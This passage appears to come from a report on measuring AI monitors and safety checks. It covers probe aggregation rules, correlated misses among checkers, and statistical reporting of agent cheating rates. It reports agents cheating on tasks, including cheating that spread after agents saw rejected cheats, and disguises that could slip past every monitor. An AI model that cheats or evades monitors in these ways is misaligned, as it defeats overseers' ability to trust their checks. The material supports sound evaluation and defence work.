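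Studies disagree about which rule works best, probably because they test for different things. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors on long answers from two models. Taking the maximum worked better than averaging on the smaller model and equally well on the larger one. An answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked items lacked support, so an answer with one made-up item in 20 was acceptable. A developer who can't tolerate any made-up items would need a different test.

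By contrast, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that averaging activations over a response gave the most reliable results on unfamiliar kinds of data. Its probes estimated a model's uncertainty, and signs of uncertainty may be spread across many tokens instead of a few.

Work on detecting harmful requests has found problems both with averaging scores across a text and with relying on a few tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that a weighted average triggered too often on long texts, and proposed using the highest-scoring tokens so that a short harmful passage wouldn't be diluted. But *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged harmless technical text because of a few alarming keywords. Its own detector needs evidence from more of the surrounding text and correctly classified those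 examples as harmless.

Developers should therefore test the complete rule on complete responses of realistic length. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly measures precision, recall and F1 for tokens, which don't determine how many responses a monitor would wrongly flag or miss.

Even a response-level average can hide changes in the verdicts. If a software update corrects 1% of a detector's verdicts and makes another 1% wrong, the detector's accuracy stays the same although 2% of its verdicts have changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes under small differences in numerical precision and in how many inputs the computer processed together. The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times as large as the change in accuracy. Nearly all the changes occurred where the numerical differences had led the model to write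 different tokens. The paper recommends measuring agreement on each example.

### Will at least one check catch it?

Developers often combine several checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of harmful responses. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25%. If the misses have a correlation ρ, and each checker misses a share p, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

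If two checkers each catch 95% of harmful responses and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% of harmful responses get past both. That is about ten times as many as if their misses were independent. The second checker catches only 47.5% of the harmful responses that the first one misses.

How much a third checker helps depends on why the misses are correlated. If some responses are harder to judge than others, as in the beta-binomial model, adding a third checker with the same miss rate and correlations lowers joint misses to 1.8%, compared with about 0.01% if the misses were independent. If a common cause makes all the checkers fail together, such as a disguise that none of them can detect, joint misses stay at about 2.6%.

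The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every version got more than 99% of a million tests right, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. The programmers worked separately but tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

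Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using a second company's model as a checker may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests. Copies of a single model can be even less useful as checks on each other, as with the three that judged Hanabi players.

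Developers can measure joint misses by running every checker on the same set of known harmful cases. With 200 cases and the miss rates above, they should expect about five joint misses if the correlation is 0.5, but usually none or one if misses are independent. The result holds only for the kinds of cases in the set. An attacker who finds a disguise that fools every checker can use it repeatedly, so joint misses could be far more common in deployment.

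Catching a failure also may not prevent the harm. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated. The reviewer was over 99% accurate on these submissions, but the system as a whole failed in about a third of cases.

### Reporting both levels

Element scores are most useful while there is still time to fix a problem. They help locate faults and detect small changes, and they can provide warning before any complete failure occurs. For example, the highest elicitation probability can rise even though every sampled response has been safe.

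Whole-structure scores are a better basis than part-level scores for deciding whether to release or rely on a system, as long as the whole is chosen to match the harm in question. A single leak may be enough to fail a run by an agent that handles passwords, while a run by an agent that drafts reports may still succeed with one clumsy sentence. The relevant whole could also be a conversation, a team of agents or a year of use.

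The two scores serve different needs, so evaluators should publish both for the same outputs and define what counts as an element and what counts as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a monitor for cheating that labels each action and also the whole record of a run.

A report should give the independence prediction next to the whole-structure score so that readers can see how much the two differ. Where possible, the prediction should be calculated from the accuracy of each element.

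Reports should also state how many responses or runs had no errors, one error, two errors and so on. This distinguishes a system that makes one small mistake in many runs from one that occasionally fails completely, which matters when the second kind of failure does more damage. A full table of results for each response or run would be better still, because others could use it to calculate how often failures occur together and to try different definitions of success.

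Measuring rare failures also requires an estimate of the grader's error rate. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of honest runs, those mistakes could account for more than half of a measured cheating rate of 0.8%. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were not cheats, so language models without access to the experimental conditions also read every flagged submission. AISI, by contrast, warns that its monitor may miss some cheating, so it presents its rates as lower bounds.

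Margins of error should be calculated with each object, such as a test scenario, as a cluster, because repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. Suppose an agent does 20 runs in each of 25 scenarios and cheats four times, all in one scenario. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives a cheating rate of 0.8% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Using the 25 scenario rates as the data gives the same average, but a standard error of 0.8 points.

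With so few failures, the usual interval of two standard errors on each side would extend below zero, so an exact calculation is more informative. If the 25 scenarios are a random sample of a wider range of tasks, finding cheating in one of them is compatible with cheating in 0.1% to 20% of those tasks.

The clusters may also be larger than single scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's 25 scenarios come from only 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. If scenarios in the same environment share a weakness, it is safer to calculate the interval using environments as the clusters.

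Vaid's networks show that the number of runs can be misleading. On one problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules. If the submissions were independent, we could be 95% confident that the cheating rate was below 0.1%. But on another problem, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% when honest agents gave no warnings. The 3,055 submissions all come from one problem, so they are a sample of one for a claim about programming problems in general.
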